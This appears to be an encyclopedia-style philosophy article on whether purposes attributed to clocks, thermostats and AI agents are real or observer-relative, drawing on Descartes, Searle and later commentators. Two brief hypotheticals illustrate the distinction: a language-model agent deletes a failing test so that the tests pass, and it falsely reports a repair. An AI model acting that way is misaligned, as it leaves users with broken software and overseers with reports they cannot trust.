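# The intentional stance and whether purposes in machines are real or observer-relative

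## What it means to say that a machine has a purpose

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what such an agent would believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named the method and applied it to people, animals and machines. It often works on machines, but people disagree about what its success shows. A purpose attribution is a statement that a thing has a function or a goal, such as "a clock is for telling the time" or "the thermostat is trying to keep the room warm". Such a statement may describe something in the device, or it may only express the standpoint of whoever made, uses or watches the device.

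People attribute purposes to machines as different as clocks and AI agents. The owner of a pendulum clock that loses ten minutes a day says that it is for telling the time and does so badly. A radio-controlled clock picks up a time signal every night and moves its hands to match. People say that it, too, is for telling the time, and add that it corrects itself. A thermostat switches the boiler on when the temperature falls below 20 degrees and off when it rises above, and the household says that it tries to keep the room at 20. An agent built on a language model is a program that lets the text-predicting model issue commands, feeds the results back to it and repeats this until the task is over. Asked to repair a fault in a piece of software, the agent opens files, changes a line, runs the tests and changes another line. Its user says that it wants to finish the task, and perhaps also that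 it thinks the fault is in a different file.

### Functions and goals

These remarks mix two ideas, function and goal. A function is what a thing or a part is for. A goal is a state that a system itself pursues, or that people say it pursues. The pendulum clock has a function but no goal. If someone pushes its hands forward an hour, it will stay an hour fast, because nothing in the mechanism responds to the difference. If someone does the same to the radio-controlled clock, it will show the right time again by morning, so people are more willing to say that it has a goal.

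The thermostat seems to have both a function, which is to keep the people in the house comfortable, and a goal, which is a reading of 20 degrees. Reaching the goal usually serves the function, but it may not if the thermostat sits just above a radiator. The air around it reaches 20 degrees within minutes, the boiler shuts off, and the far end of the room stays at 16. The thermostat reaches its goal every time but serves its function poorly. Similarly, the agent could delete the failing test instead of fixing the fault. An onlooker may well then say that its goal was to make the tests pass, although its function was to fix the program.

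People are a familiar example of something that can have a goal without having a function. Someone walking to the shop for milk is pursuing a goal, but the person is not *for* anything. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, the American philosopher John Searle (1995) remarks that policemen and professors have functions but human beings as such have none, unless one sees them as parts of some larger system in which, say, they serve God.

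Objects that nobody manufactured can also have functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry gives the standard philosophical definition of an artefact as an object that someone made intentionally to accomplish some purpose. A stone from the beach that holds down a pile of papers does not meet that definition, but it still has a function.

### Malfunction

The slow clock is the hardest of these cases to fit into a physical picture of the world, although it is the simplest machine. For small swings, the time that a pendulum takes to go back and forth is

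T = 2π√(L/g),

where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. A pendulum that takes one second for each swing in one direction is about 99.4 centimetres long. Make it 14 millimetres longer and the clock loses ten minutes a day. All of that follows from the formula. What does not follow is that the pendulum is 14 millimetres *too* long, for the formula holds of the long pendulum as strictly as of the short one. René Descartes noticed as much about badly made clocks in the seventeenth century.

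Calling part of a clock "too long" presupposes a standard, and the same clock can be bad by one standard and good by another. Observatories used to keep clocks that ran on star time, which gain just under four minutes a day on ordinary clocks. Such a clock would be wrong in a kitchen but right in an observatory, where an ordinary clock would be wrong.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* that we could not tell from a complete physical and chemical map of an object whether it is a machine or, if it is, how it works and for what purpose. He added that the principles on which a machine works can never explain why it breaks down, and that only its physical and chemical structure can. The blog post *Saved By A Story-Teller* (2011) reproduces the passage. So physics can explain why a clock is slow, but not why slowness counts as a failure. In *Life's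 Irreducible Structure*, Polanyi compares the structure of a machine to the slope down which Galileo rolled balls, because Galileo chose the slope's angle and the laws of mechanics did not determine it.

Polanyi's argument does not show that a clock's purpose depends on the observer. A physical description of the clock as it is today leaves out the owner's opinion of it, but it also leaves out who built it, what the builder intended, and why people kept making clocks of that design. The clock's purpose could depend on any of these.

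A thing malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do. A clock does not malfunction by failing to boil water, because it is not supposed to boil water. Searle gives the example of safety valves so badly made that they never prevent an explosion. Preventing explosions is still their function, so a thing's function cannot be whatever it brings about. Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts*, takes such judgements to be part of what separates artefacts from natural objects. A drill, for example, can be good or poor, and it can work correctly or malfunction. Yet a drill does its job through its physical and chemical make-up, as De Ridder (2006) points out in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, and an explanation that runs from the make-up to the job seems to move from how things are to how they should be.

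Malfunction is a good test of any theory of purpose. A theory fails to explain purpose if it cannot distinguish a clock that runs slow from an object whose hands just happen to turn at that rate.

A machine can miss its goal without malfunctioning. If the boiler breaks down in January, the room falls to 12 degrees even though the thermostat is working perfectly and still signalling for heat. It can be hard to tell whether the agent has malfunctioned or only missed its goal. Suppose it reports that it has repaired the fault when it has not. The computer did the arithmetic as correctly as it does in a successful run, so we need some further reason to call the report a mistake rather than just a different output.

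### Observer-relative is not a matter of opinion

Intrinsic features belong to a thing whatever anyone thinks of it or does with it, while observer-relative features belong to it only in relation to the attitudes of makers, users or onlookers. Searle's example is a screwdriver. The object has a certain mass and is made partly of wood and partly of metal, and those features are intrinsic. It is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one, so that feature is observer-relative. As a rough test, he suggests asking whether the feature could exist if there had never been any sentient beings. Without them, the object could still have its mass but could not be a screwdriver.

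Mental states are an exception to this test. They could not exist without a mind, but Searle counts them as intrinsic features of whoever has them. The fact that people treat the object as a screwdriver is therefore intrinsic to those people, even though the object is a screwdriver only relative to observers. In a later article, *Social Ontology* (2006), he replaced "intrinsic" with "observer-independent", which is perhaps clearer.

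Searle distinguishes being observer-relative from being subjective, though the two are easily confused. He calls a claim epistemically objective if one can establish whether it is true whatever one's own attitudes or feelings, as with the claim that Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632. Whether Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens is subjective in this sense. A claim can be subjective even when it is about things that exist independently of observers, such as the claim that Mount Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney. It can also be objective when it is about something observer-relative. Whether a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill depends on what people think and do, yet in Searle's view a person who denies that it is one is mistaken. So even if the kitchen clock has its function only in relation to people, somebody who takes it for a barometer is wrong, and anyone with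 a time signal can check how slow it is.

In *Screwdriver Philosophy*, the Dutch philosopher Peter Kroes (2003) found a gap in this view by asking when exactly an object is a screwdriver. Searle himself grants that a coin can turn a screw without being a screwdriver, so being physically fit for the job is not enough. One might reply that the coin's designers intended it for something else, but Kroes asks why their intentions should outrank those of the users or producers, and Searle does not say. The objection leaves the difference between observer-relative and subjective intact, but it shows that "relative to observers" is incomplete without specifying which observers. A clock's maker may have built it to keep time, for example, while its owner bought it as an ornament.

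The assumption that anything dependent on minds is therefore less real is also open to dispute. The *Artifact* entry sets out two opposed replies. Amie Thomasson denies that something must be independent of minds to be real, and she makes human intentions part of what it is to be an artefact of a given kind. She would therefore refuse to choose between "real" and "observer-relative". Crawford Elder argues that artefact kinds are independent of minds. In his view, a history of copying that began long before any particular craftsman started work determines what floor lamps are for, much as such a history determines what cats' whiskers are for.

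### What needs a mind, and when

Some features need a mind only to bring them about, while others need one for as long as they last. If every person vanished tonight, the banknotes in the till would stop being money at once. But the gearwheels of the pendulum clock would keep the shape the clockmaker cut, the radio-controlled clock would go on resetting itself as long as the transmitter sent its signal, and the thermostat would run the boiler until the fuel ran out.

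Searle's remarks suggest two different answers to whether the pendulum clock would still be for telling the time. He thinks that the functions people give to things by using them generally depend on people's continuing attitudes. A bathtub needs continued use in order to function as a bathtub, whereas a heart functions even when nobody pays attention to it. But his own formula for the screwdriver allows that it is enough for people to have *made* it for the purpose, and the making is already finished. Lynne Rudder Baker, whose view the *Artifact* entry describes, emphasizes the making. If a cosmic ray struck a sheet of scrap metal in a swamp and turned it red with white lettering, the result might look exactly like a stop sign, but on her account it would not be one, because no one who understood stop signs had intended to make one.

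A feature of a machine is not observer-relative just because someone designed it. Searle's test is whether the feature could exist without minds, not whether a mind in fact produced it. Engineers designed the thermostat to switch on below 20 degrees, but they also designed the shape of the spring inside it, and that shape is intrinsic.

### Aboutness, original and derived

Talk of goals also involves what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something or directed at something. A belief can be about icebergs, for example, but an iceberg is not about anything (Dennett and Haugeland, *Intentionality*, 1987). Intending to do something is only one of many states that have intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets.

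Beliefs and desires can be about things that do not exist, whereas a person must exist for anyone to sit next to them. People have believed in Poseidon, and someone can want a two-ton diamond though there has never been one. What someone believes or wants also depends on how the object is described. Somebody who hopes that Jones will marry his sister need not hope that the Mad Strangler will, even if Jones is the Mad Strangler. Goals share at least the first of these features. While a thermostat keeps the boiler running, the 20-degree room it supposedly aims for does not exist yet, and if the boiler fails it never will.

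A thing can also be about something only because people use it that way. The sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is a row of ink marks, and it is about Napoleon because people who know of him use those marks to communicate about him. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists pictures and signposts as other examples. A thing has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right, and the usual candidates are thoughts.

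Dennett and Haugeland applied the distinction between original and derived intentionality to machines by imagining an encyclopedia turned into a computer system that answers questions. A naive user might take the system for a person. On the familiar view it is still a tool, and its only goal, answering correctly, is "artificial and derived". A chess computer has states that represent the position on the board and, in a manner of speaking, the goal of beating its opponent, but these too would be derived. Dennett and Haugeland present this view without endorsing it, calling it a "persuasive theme" but not really an argument. Dennett later attacked the distinction itself, and with it the idea that human beings have original intentionality. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that his discussion does not show that the contents of thoughts are derived.

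Of the four devices, the agent is most like that imaginary encyclopedia. Few would dispute that the English words it produces get their meaning from the people who speak English. It is less clear whether the internal states that lead it to open one file rather than another are about that file in their own right, or only because engineers and users find it convenient to describe them that way.

Attributing a purpose to anything raises two questions. Suppose the owner of a slow clock says that it is for telling the time. Can that statement be true, or is it a figure of speech, like calling the sea angry? If it can be true, does the fact that makes it true, which philosophers call its truth-maker, lie in the clock as it is now, in the history that produced it, or in the person looking at it?

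## Descartes' clock and the two senses of "nature"

Descartes brings up the badly made clock in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) to deal with a problem about God. By the sixth Meditation he has concluded that God exists, does not deceive, and gave people their senses. He thinks the senses are there to signal to the mind what will benefit or harm the human being it is part of, not to show what bodies are like in themselves. Pain makes people draw back from fire, and thirst makes them drink. But people sometimes come to harm by following these signals, and then it looks as though God has deceived them.

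Descartes easily explains one such case, in which someone eats poisoned food because it tastes pleasant. The person's nature prompted a desire for the taste, not for the poison. This shows only that human nature is not all-knowing, which is to be expected of a finite creature.

Dropsy, an old name for swelling from excess fluid in the body, is a harder case. Descartes supposes that a patient with dropsy may be thirsty when drinking would make the disease worse, so this time the patient desires the very thing that does the harm. Descartes argues that we can't resolve the difficulty by saying that illness has corrupted the patient's nature. A sick man is as much God's creature as a healthy one, so it would be just as hard to understand why a good God gave him a nature that misleads him.

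Descartes compares a patient with dropsy to a clock made of wheels and weights. A badly made clock that shows the wrong time obeys all the laws of nature just as strictly as one that does everything the clockmaker wished. Descartes asks the reader to think of the human body, too, as a machine, made of bones, nerves, muscles, veins, blood and skin, which would go through all its involuntary movements even if there were no mind in it. In dropsy the throat dries out, the dryness acts on the nerves, the nerves set other parts moving, and the body drinks and gets worse. Each step is as natural as it would be in a healthy body that needed water.

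Descartes distinguishes two senses of "nature". In the first, telling the time belongs to a clock's nature, so a clock that shows the wrong time has departed from its nature. In the second, a thing's nature is what is really found in the thing, and no clock can depart from that. Descartes writes that nature in the first sense is "simply a label which depends on my thought", because the speaker applies it by comparing the clock with an idea of a well-made one. He calls such a label an extrinsic denomination, the scholastic term for a description that fits a thing because of something outside it, as a wall is "seen" because somebody is looking at it.

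Descartes' first readers were used to inaccurate clocks. According to McLaughlin (2023), in *Final Causes and the Clockwork Universe*, the error of clocks fell below seven minutes a day only in the later seventeenth century. Towns employed a "governor" who climbed the tower to wind the clock and reset it by a sundial, so that clock and governor together did what a radio-controlled clock now does alone. A clock that lost ten minutes a day would have been respectable in 1641, but today its owner would take it to be repaired, though the mechanism might be the same. That gives Descartes some support, since the accuracy required of a good clock has depended on what people could get. Even the clock's purpose was less settled than it now seems. Great public clocks displayed the planets, the signs of the zodiac and scenes from the lives of saints, and McLaughlin says that historians of technology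 more or less agree that telling the time was not their primary purpose.

### Why thirst can be mistaken

Descartes treats the human body on its own the same way he treats the clock. If we call its nature corrupted because its throat is dry when it does not need drink, we are only applying a label. But he makes an exception for the whole human being, a mind united with a body. When a person is thirsty and drink would do harm, Descartes calls this "a genuine error of nature".

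The union of mind and body adds the sensation of thirst to the physical state of a dry throat. Thirst is a confused thought that makes the person want to drink. Descartes insists that a person feels damage to the body as pain, rather than observing it as a pilot observes damage to a ship. In his view, mind and body make up a single thing, so events in the body can be good or bad for that thing without an onlooker comparing it with an idea of a better one. God has also given it sensations that prompt it to seek what helps and avoid what harms, and these promptings are really found in it. A thirst that leads to harm therefore falls short of a standard that belongs to the person's own nature.

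That leaves Descartes with a real error to reconcile with God's goodness. He does so with an account of how the nerves work:

1. The mind is indivisible, and the body acts on it only through the brain, perhaps only through one very small part of the brain. Whenever that part is in the same state, the mind has the same sensation, whatever is going on in the rest of the body.
2. A nerve is like a cord with the points A, B, C and D along it. Pulling at D moves A, but pulling at B or C moves A in the same way. So a disturbance of the nerve in the thigh or the back can produce the motion in the brain that an injury to the foot usually produces, and the person feels a pain in the foot.
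3. Each motion in that part of the brain gives the mind only one sensation. God could have chosen any, and the best choice was the one that most effectively and most often helps to keep a person healthy.
4. A dry throat usually means that the body needs water. It is better that thirst should mislead the few who have dropsy than that it should always mislead people in good health.

If a dry throat came from lack of water a thousand times for every time it came from dropsy, a creature that always felt thirst when its throat was dry would go wrong once, while one that never did would go wrong a thousand times. Descartes adds that people can usually correct the remaining errors, because they have several senses, a memory and an understanding that can find the causes of error. The third step is the most open to doubt. One may ask why an omnipotent God did not give dropsy its own motion in the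 brain, and Descartes says only that human nature, as a compound of mind and body, must sometimes be liable to error.

Most of this account would fit a thermostat mounted above a radiator. Its metal strip bends whether the whole room is warm or only the air around the strip. Bending usually goes with a warm room, so the designer made it the signal to switch off the boiler, but here the radiator heats the strip first and the boiler switches off too early. As in dropsy, one signal has a usual cause and an unusual one. Yet by Descartes' principles nothing in the thermostat is in error, and an owner who says it is wrong is comparing it with an idea of a thermostat in a better place. The pattern of causes therefore cannot make the patient's thirst a true error, which depends entirely on there being a mind that feels the thirst.

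A language-model agent that wrongly reports a repair would be in the same position as the thermostat, unless it had a mind. Descartes thought conversation could show whether something had one. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he argued that one could build a machine that utters words, but not one that arranges them in varied ways to answer the meaning of whatever people say to it, as even the dullest human beings can. A program that discusses a software fault and then looks for it poses a difficulty for this test. A follower of Descartes would have to grant the program a mind or stop treating conversation as the sign of one, and the clock passage does not help with that choice.

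### The ban on final causes

Descartes explains thirst by what it is for, which appears to break a rule of his own. In the vocabulary he inherited from Aristotle's followers, a thing's final cause is the purpose for which it exists or happens, and its efficient cause is what brings it about. In the Fourth Meditation, he calls the customary search for final causes totally useless in physics. He argues that God's nature is immense and incomprehensible and his own is weak and limited, so it would be rash to think he could discover God's purposes. He repeats the ban in *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), on the ground that we should not assume God shares his plans with us.

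Pierre Gassendi objected that the usefulness of the parts of plants and animals is good evidence of what God intended. Descartes replied that this usefulness is a reason to admire God as their maker, or efficient cause, but that nobody can work out from it why he made them. Guessing at God's purposes may be pious in ethics, he thought, but physics needs firmer arguments. McLaughlin finds this modesty somewhat disingenuous. A generation later, Robert Boyle complained that the Cartesians acknowledged a wise author of nature but refused to conclude that he had designed anything for the use it serves.

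Read literally, the ban concerns what people can know. *Not Dead Yet* (2020) distinguishes the worry that we have no reliable way of investigating final causes, even if they exist, from Spinoza's bolder claim that they are human fictions. The clock passage does not depend on that worry. God's purposes may be hidden, but anyone can ask a clockmaker what a clock is for, and Descartes still holds that the purpose is extraneous to the clock. He seems to have held this view about things in general, since the student Frans Burman reports him as saying that knowledge of a thing's purpose never leads to knowledge of the thing itself.

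Descartes also complained that scholastic physics credited lifeless bodies with "little souls" that know the ends towards which they move. Schmaltz, in *Descartes's Critique of Scholastic Teleology*, takes this to show that the critique is qualified. Minds really act for ends, so Descartes can allow final causes in finite minds, and Schmaltz thinks he also allows a kind of purposiveness in the union of mind and body that does not depend on God's purposes.

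Descartes' physiology is harder to reconcile with the ban. He spent much of his working life on anatomy, and he describes what the parts of the body do in the same terms as any physician. In the *Discourse* he says that one heart valve has two flaps because two can conveniently close its oval opening, while the other valves have three because their openings are round, which sounds like an explanation by purpose. According to a review in Metapsychology of Dennis Des Chene's book *Spirits and Clocks*, if we can't appeal to God's intentions, what makes something a heart can't depend on them, and ordinary talk about the use of organs becomes hard to justify.

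### Ends that belong to the creature

Descartes thus bans purposes from physics, explains human sensations by their purposes, and describes animal bodies as if they had purposes. Detlefsen, in *Teleology and natures in Descartes' Sixth Meditation* (2013), points out that each of these practices is in tension with the other two. Teleology is the study of the ends or purposes of things.

She begins with Alison Simmons's 2001 solution. Simmons starts from three kinds of teleology that medieval philosophers distinguished: the ends that God has in creating, the ends that rational creatures consciously pursue, and the ends of bodies and parts that do not reason. She reads Descartes as excluding the first two from physics but not the third, as long as talk of such ends does not interfere with the search for efficient causes. Sensation and digestion can then serve an end of the human being, which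 is to keep the body in a state that allows the mind to remain united with it. For Simmons, nothing else in nature is organized around an end in this way, including clocks, dogs and human bodies without minds.

Simmons considers the objection that if God made everything, the ends of creatures seem to be God's ends under another name. She answers with a distinction that Jean La Porte drew in 1928 between the ends that move God to create something and the ends he gives to the thing he creates. La Porte found it in Thomas Aquinas and in Guillaume Gibieuf, from whom Descartes would have known it. Physicists should not ask why God wanted there to be eyes, since that is a question about God, but it is a fact about the animal that its eyes help it survive. Simmons describes ends of this second kind as ends *with* which God creates creatures, not ends *for* which he creates them.

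Detlefsen thinks this is on the right track but incomplete. Explaining the harm of dropsy by an end that God conferred still relies, indirectly, on a claim about what God wanted. It also relies on something outside the human being, although Descartes had said that the error lies in the thing itself. She thinks we still need an account of what it is about the union of mind and body that gives it an end of its own.

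To supply one, she goes back to two ancient models. In Platonic teleology, a thing's end is in the mind of someone outside it and belongs to that person, as a table's purpose belongs to the carpenter. In Aristotelian teleology, the end is internal. An acorn contains a principle of change directed at becoming an oak, and neither the acorn nor anyone else has to be aware of it. Aristotle also allows living things to have incidental ends, which do not accord with their natures. A dog has survival as its own end, but people may also give it an incidental one by using it for dogfights. Aristotle holds that artefacts have only incidental ends.

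Descartes' mechanics leaves no room for internal purposes. Matter moves according to the laws of motion until something else gets in its way, and it does not aim at a stopping point. Any purpose we ascribe to a purely material thing can therefore only be Platonic, meaning that it belongs to a maker or a user. Detlefsen infers, though Descartes did not spell this out, that if nothing in the clock favours one end over another, no use of the clock is more proper than any other. Using a fine clock as a doorstop may insult the clockmaker, but that does not bear on what the clock is. The same holds for the dog. Even if we knew that God intended it to survive, we could just as legitimately say that it exists to fight other dogs for our amusement, provided that God had put nothing in its nature to reflect his intention.

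Kroes asks why a designer's intentions should count for more than a user's. On Detlefsen's reading, Descartes would answer that they do not. The slow clock is a bad timekeeper and a good doorstop, and there is no further question about which it really is.

### Three accounts of the union

Human beings are supposed to be different, and Detlefsen considers three explanations of why.

According to the oldest reading, the soul is the form of the body, much as medieval Aristotelians thought, and gives the body an inner purpose by animating it. Paul Hoffman and others have defended this reading. Detlefsen objects that for Descartes the soul does not animate the body. The body digests, grows and avoids injury mechanically, and animals do the same without any soul. Nor does the mind have and carry out a plan for keeping the body alive.

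Another possibility is that the mind confers value on the body. The body is only matter in motion, but the mind takes pleasure in some of the body's states and suffers from others, and the purposiveness of the human being consists in nothing more. The mind would relate to the body exactly as a user relates to a clock, except that the mind is part of the human being. This keeps purposes out of physics entirely and does not bring in God. But it does not explain why a mind and its body should form a unit when a mind and its clock do not. Nobody can put down their body as they can a clock, yet Descartes never says in the Sixth Meditation what this special tie consists in. The proposal also leaves his physiology without any purposes.

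Detlefsen prefers a third account, in which the mind *recognizes* a value already in the body, though it sometimes makes mistakes. She finds support in a letter where Descartes supposes that the soul felt joy at the first moment of its union with the body. He thought the body's good condition caused the joy, so the body must have been in good condition beforehand. On this account, the mind of someone with dropsy mistakenly takes drink to be good for the body. But if bodies can be in good or bad condition before any mind judges them, they have ends of their own, which Descartes denies in the passage about the clock.

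Detlefsen tries to reduce the difficulty by distinguishing two levels. At the level of metaphysics, which concerns what matter is, there are no ends, and the Sixth Meditation is about that level. At the level of physics, the parts of living bodies are arranged so that the bodies feed, grow, repair themselves and stay alive, and to that extent they really have self-preservation as an end. This arrangement doesn't require a designer. Descartes had read Lucretius, who thought that such arrangements could arise by chance, and Descartes himself described a world forming out of chaos. Detlefsen also mentions a more cautious solution, which she takes from Schmaltz, that only human beings have an end of their own but we may treat animals as if they had one because their bodies are built like ours.

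Detlefsen's preferred interpretation makes Descartes consistent, and it lets a biologist study how dogs preserve themselves without giving equal attention to how they entertain spectators. But it depends on a distinction of levels that Descartes never draws, and Detlefsen admits that showing he could accept this distinction will not be easy. Her interpretation also leaves the unity of mind and body unexplained. By her criterion, a radio-controlled clock has no end of its own because it does not preserve itself. It corrects its hands but does nothing to replace a worn gear or a flat battery. Kant later made a related point about watches, in which one wheel moves another but does not produce it.

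### Functions without purposes

Deborah Brown argues that Descartes' functional explanations describe what a part contributes to the working of a system and leave open whether it ought to do so. If so, a function would not be a purpose, and talk of functions would be compatible with the ban on final causes.

Brown developed the idea with Calvin Normore in their 2019 book, *Descartes and the Ontology of Everyday Life*. According to Carriero's review, they count a result as an end only if the system acts *for the sake of* it, even if the system produces it regularly. The heart and the blood are parts of one animal because each depends on the other to operate. Brown and Normore also deny that Descartes wanted to replace the familiar world with nothing but particles. In their reading, an automaton is a real thing with its own nature, even when it is an animal and matter constantly flows in and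 out of it.

Near the end of the *Principles*, Descartes writes that telling the time is as natural to a clock with suitable wheels as bearing fruit is to a tree grown from a suitable seed. This is consistent with the Sixth Meditation, where telling the time belongs to the clock's nature only as a label, because "natural" here means that the effect follows from the arrangement of the parts. In this sense, it is just as natural for a clock with an unsuitable wheel to run slow, and for a diseased tree to stay bare. The comparison treats both as equally part of nature and gives the tree no more of a purpose than the clock.

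Brown's reading has the advantage of needing no second level that Descartes failed to mention, but it cannot account for malfunction. If a valve's function is what it contributes to the circulation of the blood, then a leaking valve contributes less, or something else, and the reading gives no grounds for saying that it has failed. This may not be a fault in an interpretation of Descartes, since he himself says that the corrupted nature of the sick body is a mere label. Brown told the Blog of the APA (2017) that how the functional and physical levels of explanation interact in Descartes is one of the most interesting questions that remain unanswered.

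### What the slow clock proves

Descartes' example shows that if a slow clock breaks no law of nature, its defect cannot consist in breaking one. He also concludes that the defect is only a label that depends on his thought and gives no information about the clock. That does not follow from the clock's obeying the laws. A hot poker and a cold one obey the laws equally well, yet the difference between them is in the pokers. Descartes needs at least two more premises to reach his conclusion.

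One premise is that nothing in the clock itself, neither its matter nor the arrangement of its parts, sets a standard for how it should run. Descartes' reason is that matter is nothing but extension, which means it fills space and has shape, size and motion, and none of these properties includes a "should". An Aristotelian would say that an acorn does contain such a standard, but would agree with Descartes about clocks, since Aristotle also denies that artefacts have ends of their own. So the premise is fairly safe for the slow clock.

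The other premise is that if the standard is not in the clock, it can only be in the thought of the person who judges. The Sixth Meditation contains no argument for this, and there are reasons to doubt it. A fossil shell and a stone that weathering happened to give the same shape obey the same laws and could be alike down to the last grain. Only the shell is a fossil, because of its origin, and that was true before anyone existed to think about it. Being a fossil therefore depends on something beyond the object's present state, but not on an observer. The standard for a clock might likewise lie in its history or in its role in a larger arrangement, as later philosophers have proposed.

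Even if the standard comes from a mind, that mind need not be the speaker's. Descartes describes a good clock as one that fulfils the clockmaker's wishes, and those are facts about the clockmaker. Suppose a visitor to an observatory sees a clock built to keep star time, compares it with an idea of a good kitchen clock and calls it fast. The visitor has made the comparison Descartes describes but is wrong about the clock, so the label cannot depend only on the speaker's thought.

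Searle restates Descartes' thought in modern terms when he argues that functions are relative to observers, and he also needs the second premise. Descartes could support it with his theory that matter is mere extension, which leaves few places outside a mind for a standard. Physicists gave up that theory long ago, so anyone who holds the premise today has to defend it in some other way.

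## The view that purposes are assigned by observers

Searle defends that premise with the example of the heart. It is an intrinsic fact that the heart pumps blood, and another that the movement of the blood helps to keep the animal alive. Someone who says that the *function* of the heart is to pump blood adds no further fact about hearts, according to Searle, but places those facts within a system of values in which it is good for the animal to live. Holding those values is an intrinsic feature of the people who hold them, but the heart has its function only in relation to such people. Searle concludes that no function is ever intrinsic, and that observers and users assign functions to hearts just as they do to clocks.

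Searle accepts that physiologists discovered what the heart is for. In his view they discovered what it causes, and they could call this its function because they already valued survival. He calls a function like this nonagentive, because nobody puts the heart to use. A clock has an agentive function, which is the use people intentionally make of it. Not every user has to know a part's function, and most drivers could not say that the drive shaft carries power from the transmission to the axles. But somebody must be able to understand what a part is for, or nobody could have given it an agentive function.

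On this account, the same principle applies to kitchen clocks and kidneys. It also explains why people speak of better and worse hearts but not of better and worse stones, unless someone is using the stone as a paperweight. Searle supports it with several arguments, some much stronger than others.

### Hearts, colds and values

Searle argues that if people thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the function of the heart would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better heart. If they valued death and extinction above all, a function of cancer would be to speed death. Hearts and tumours would not have changed, so, on this argument, their functions must come from people's values.

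Everyone can agree that people who worshipped thumping would say that hearts are for thumping, but the dispute is about whether they would be right. A reader who already believes that functions depend on values will think the heart's function has changed in the story, while a reader who doesn't will think the people in it are mistaken about hearts.

Biologists also attribute functions without sharing the values that would support them. A parasitologist can establish that the hooks on a tapeworm's head serve to anchor it in the gut, while trying to kill tapeworms. Searle allows for this when he says that the claim that money has the hidden function of keeping a system of power in place can be true relative to a purpose that the speaker does not share. But if doctor and patient both want the worm dead, only the worm has a stake in its survival, and a value that belongs to the worm is not one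 that an observer has assigned to it. Searle could answer that the parasitologist adopts the worm's point of view for the sake of argument, as a spectator can explain a good move for Black while hoping that White will win. That is a fair description of what biologists do, but it makes functions very easy to attribute. Anyone can adopt the value of thumping for the sake of argument, so the heart would already have the function of thumping.

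Searle also puts his case as a dilemma. If a philosopher defines "function" by causes alone, he objects, then functions are causes like any others and there is nothing especially functional about them. If the philosopher instead defines a function as something that furthers life, health or another thing we value, then functions are observer-relative. For the first half of the dilemma, Searle borrows from G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that no natural property could define "good". Whatever property someone proposes, such as being pleasant, one can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Searle thinks one can likewise ask of any causal definition what is especially functional about functions defined that way.

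A well-known objection to Moore's argument is that an open question shows that two expressions differ in meaning, but they may still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was H₂O all along. The phrase "causes like any others" also obscures differences between causes. Rain wears down a hill and a boiler warms a room, but only in the second case does the effect act back on its cause, because the warmth makes a thermostat switch the boiler off. Searle's opponents have tried to work out whether some difference of this sort amounts to having a function, and he can't dismiss all their answers in advance by pointing out that they mention only causes.

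Searle examines in detail the proposal, made in different versions by Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan, that a thing has a function if it exists because of what it does. On this view, hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping blood is their function, whatever anybody values. Searle objects that the definition also makes spreading germs the function of colds, since there would be no colds if they did not spread germs. Ordinary speakers would say that colds have no function, or at least not that one. He adds that his heart would still function to pump blood even if every theory of how hearts came to be reproduced turned out to be false. He accepts Millikan's definition as technical vocabulary, which is all she claims for it.

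Even if the example of colds works, it refutes only one definition of function and does not show that functions depend on observers. A better definition might exclude colds without mentioning anyone's values. For instance, it could require that the thing with the function be part of an organism and benefit that organism, and a cold is not part of the patient. It is also not clear that ordinary opinion about colds is so firm. A virologist would find nothing odd in the remark that some viruses make people sneeze because sneezing spreads them. Searle can explain why other people balk at this remark, since they do not value the welfare of germs. But his explanation does not fit the fact that they readily say what a tapeworm's hooks are for, since they do not value the welfare of tapeworms either.

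### The missing norm

Searle's remaining complaint about causal definitions is that they leave out the "supposed to". He grants that such a definition can allow for hearts that have the function of pumping and fail to pump. But it does not explain why we should call this a failure, or speak of diseased hearts and good ones. In *Social Ontology*, after noting that lots of people disagree with him about functions, Searle says that this is the argument that seems to him conclusive. Functions, he writes, are roughly causes that serve a purpose, and he asks where the purposes come from. One can set out the reasoning in four steps:

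1. If the function of a thing is to do Y, the thing is supposed to do Y.
2. No statement about what a thing causes implies that it is supposed to do anything.
3. So a statement about a thing's function says more than a statement about what it causes.
4. Only the purposes and values of conscious beings could supply what is missing.

The first two steps are plausible, and the third follows from them. Descartes gave no argument for the fourth, but Searle does. He describes a world of particles in fields of force. Some particles form living systems, a few of these systems are conscious, and consciousness brings the capacity to represent things and to want them. Searle holds that purposes first enter the world at this point. Natural selection does not introduce them earlier, because in his view one of Darwin's greatest achievements was to remove purpose from the explanation of how species arise.

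A critic can turn the second step against Searle. He holds that mental states are biological features of brains, so an owner's desire for her clock to keep time is a fact about her brain, much as the turning of the wheels is a fact about the clock. If facts about wheels cannot imply that anything is supposed to happen, it is puzzling that facts about brains can. Searle could answer from his account of intentionality. A desire is always a desire *that* something be the case, so it has a condition that the world either meets or fails to meet. When people make a clock because they want to know the time, the clock gets its standard from their desire. This is a substantive answer, but it makes the theory of functions depend entirely on a theory of minds in which conscious beings, and nothing else, have such standards in their own right.

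Miller (2005), in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, grants that one can assess whether a purpose has been achieved, and that someone with an end ought, other things being equal, to take the means to it. But he denies that Searle has shown functions to involve any stronger "ought", such as the rights and duties of a police officer. The weaker kind is enough for machines, since a slow clock wrongs nobody and only fails to do what its owner wanted.

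### Oars and substitution

Searle thinks a point of logic is "perhaps decisive". If two expressions refer to the same thing, we can usually swap them without making a true sentence false. If Jones is the Mad Strangler and Jones is six feet tall, then the Mad Strangler is six feet tall. Philosophers call a sentence *intensional*, spelt with an s, if it fails this test. Reports of people's beliefs and hopes, such as a hope about whom Jones will marry, typically fail it.

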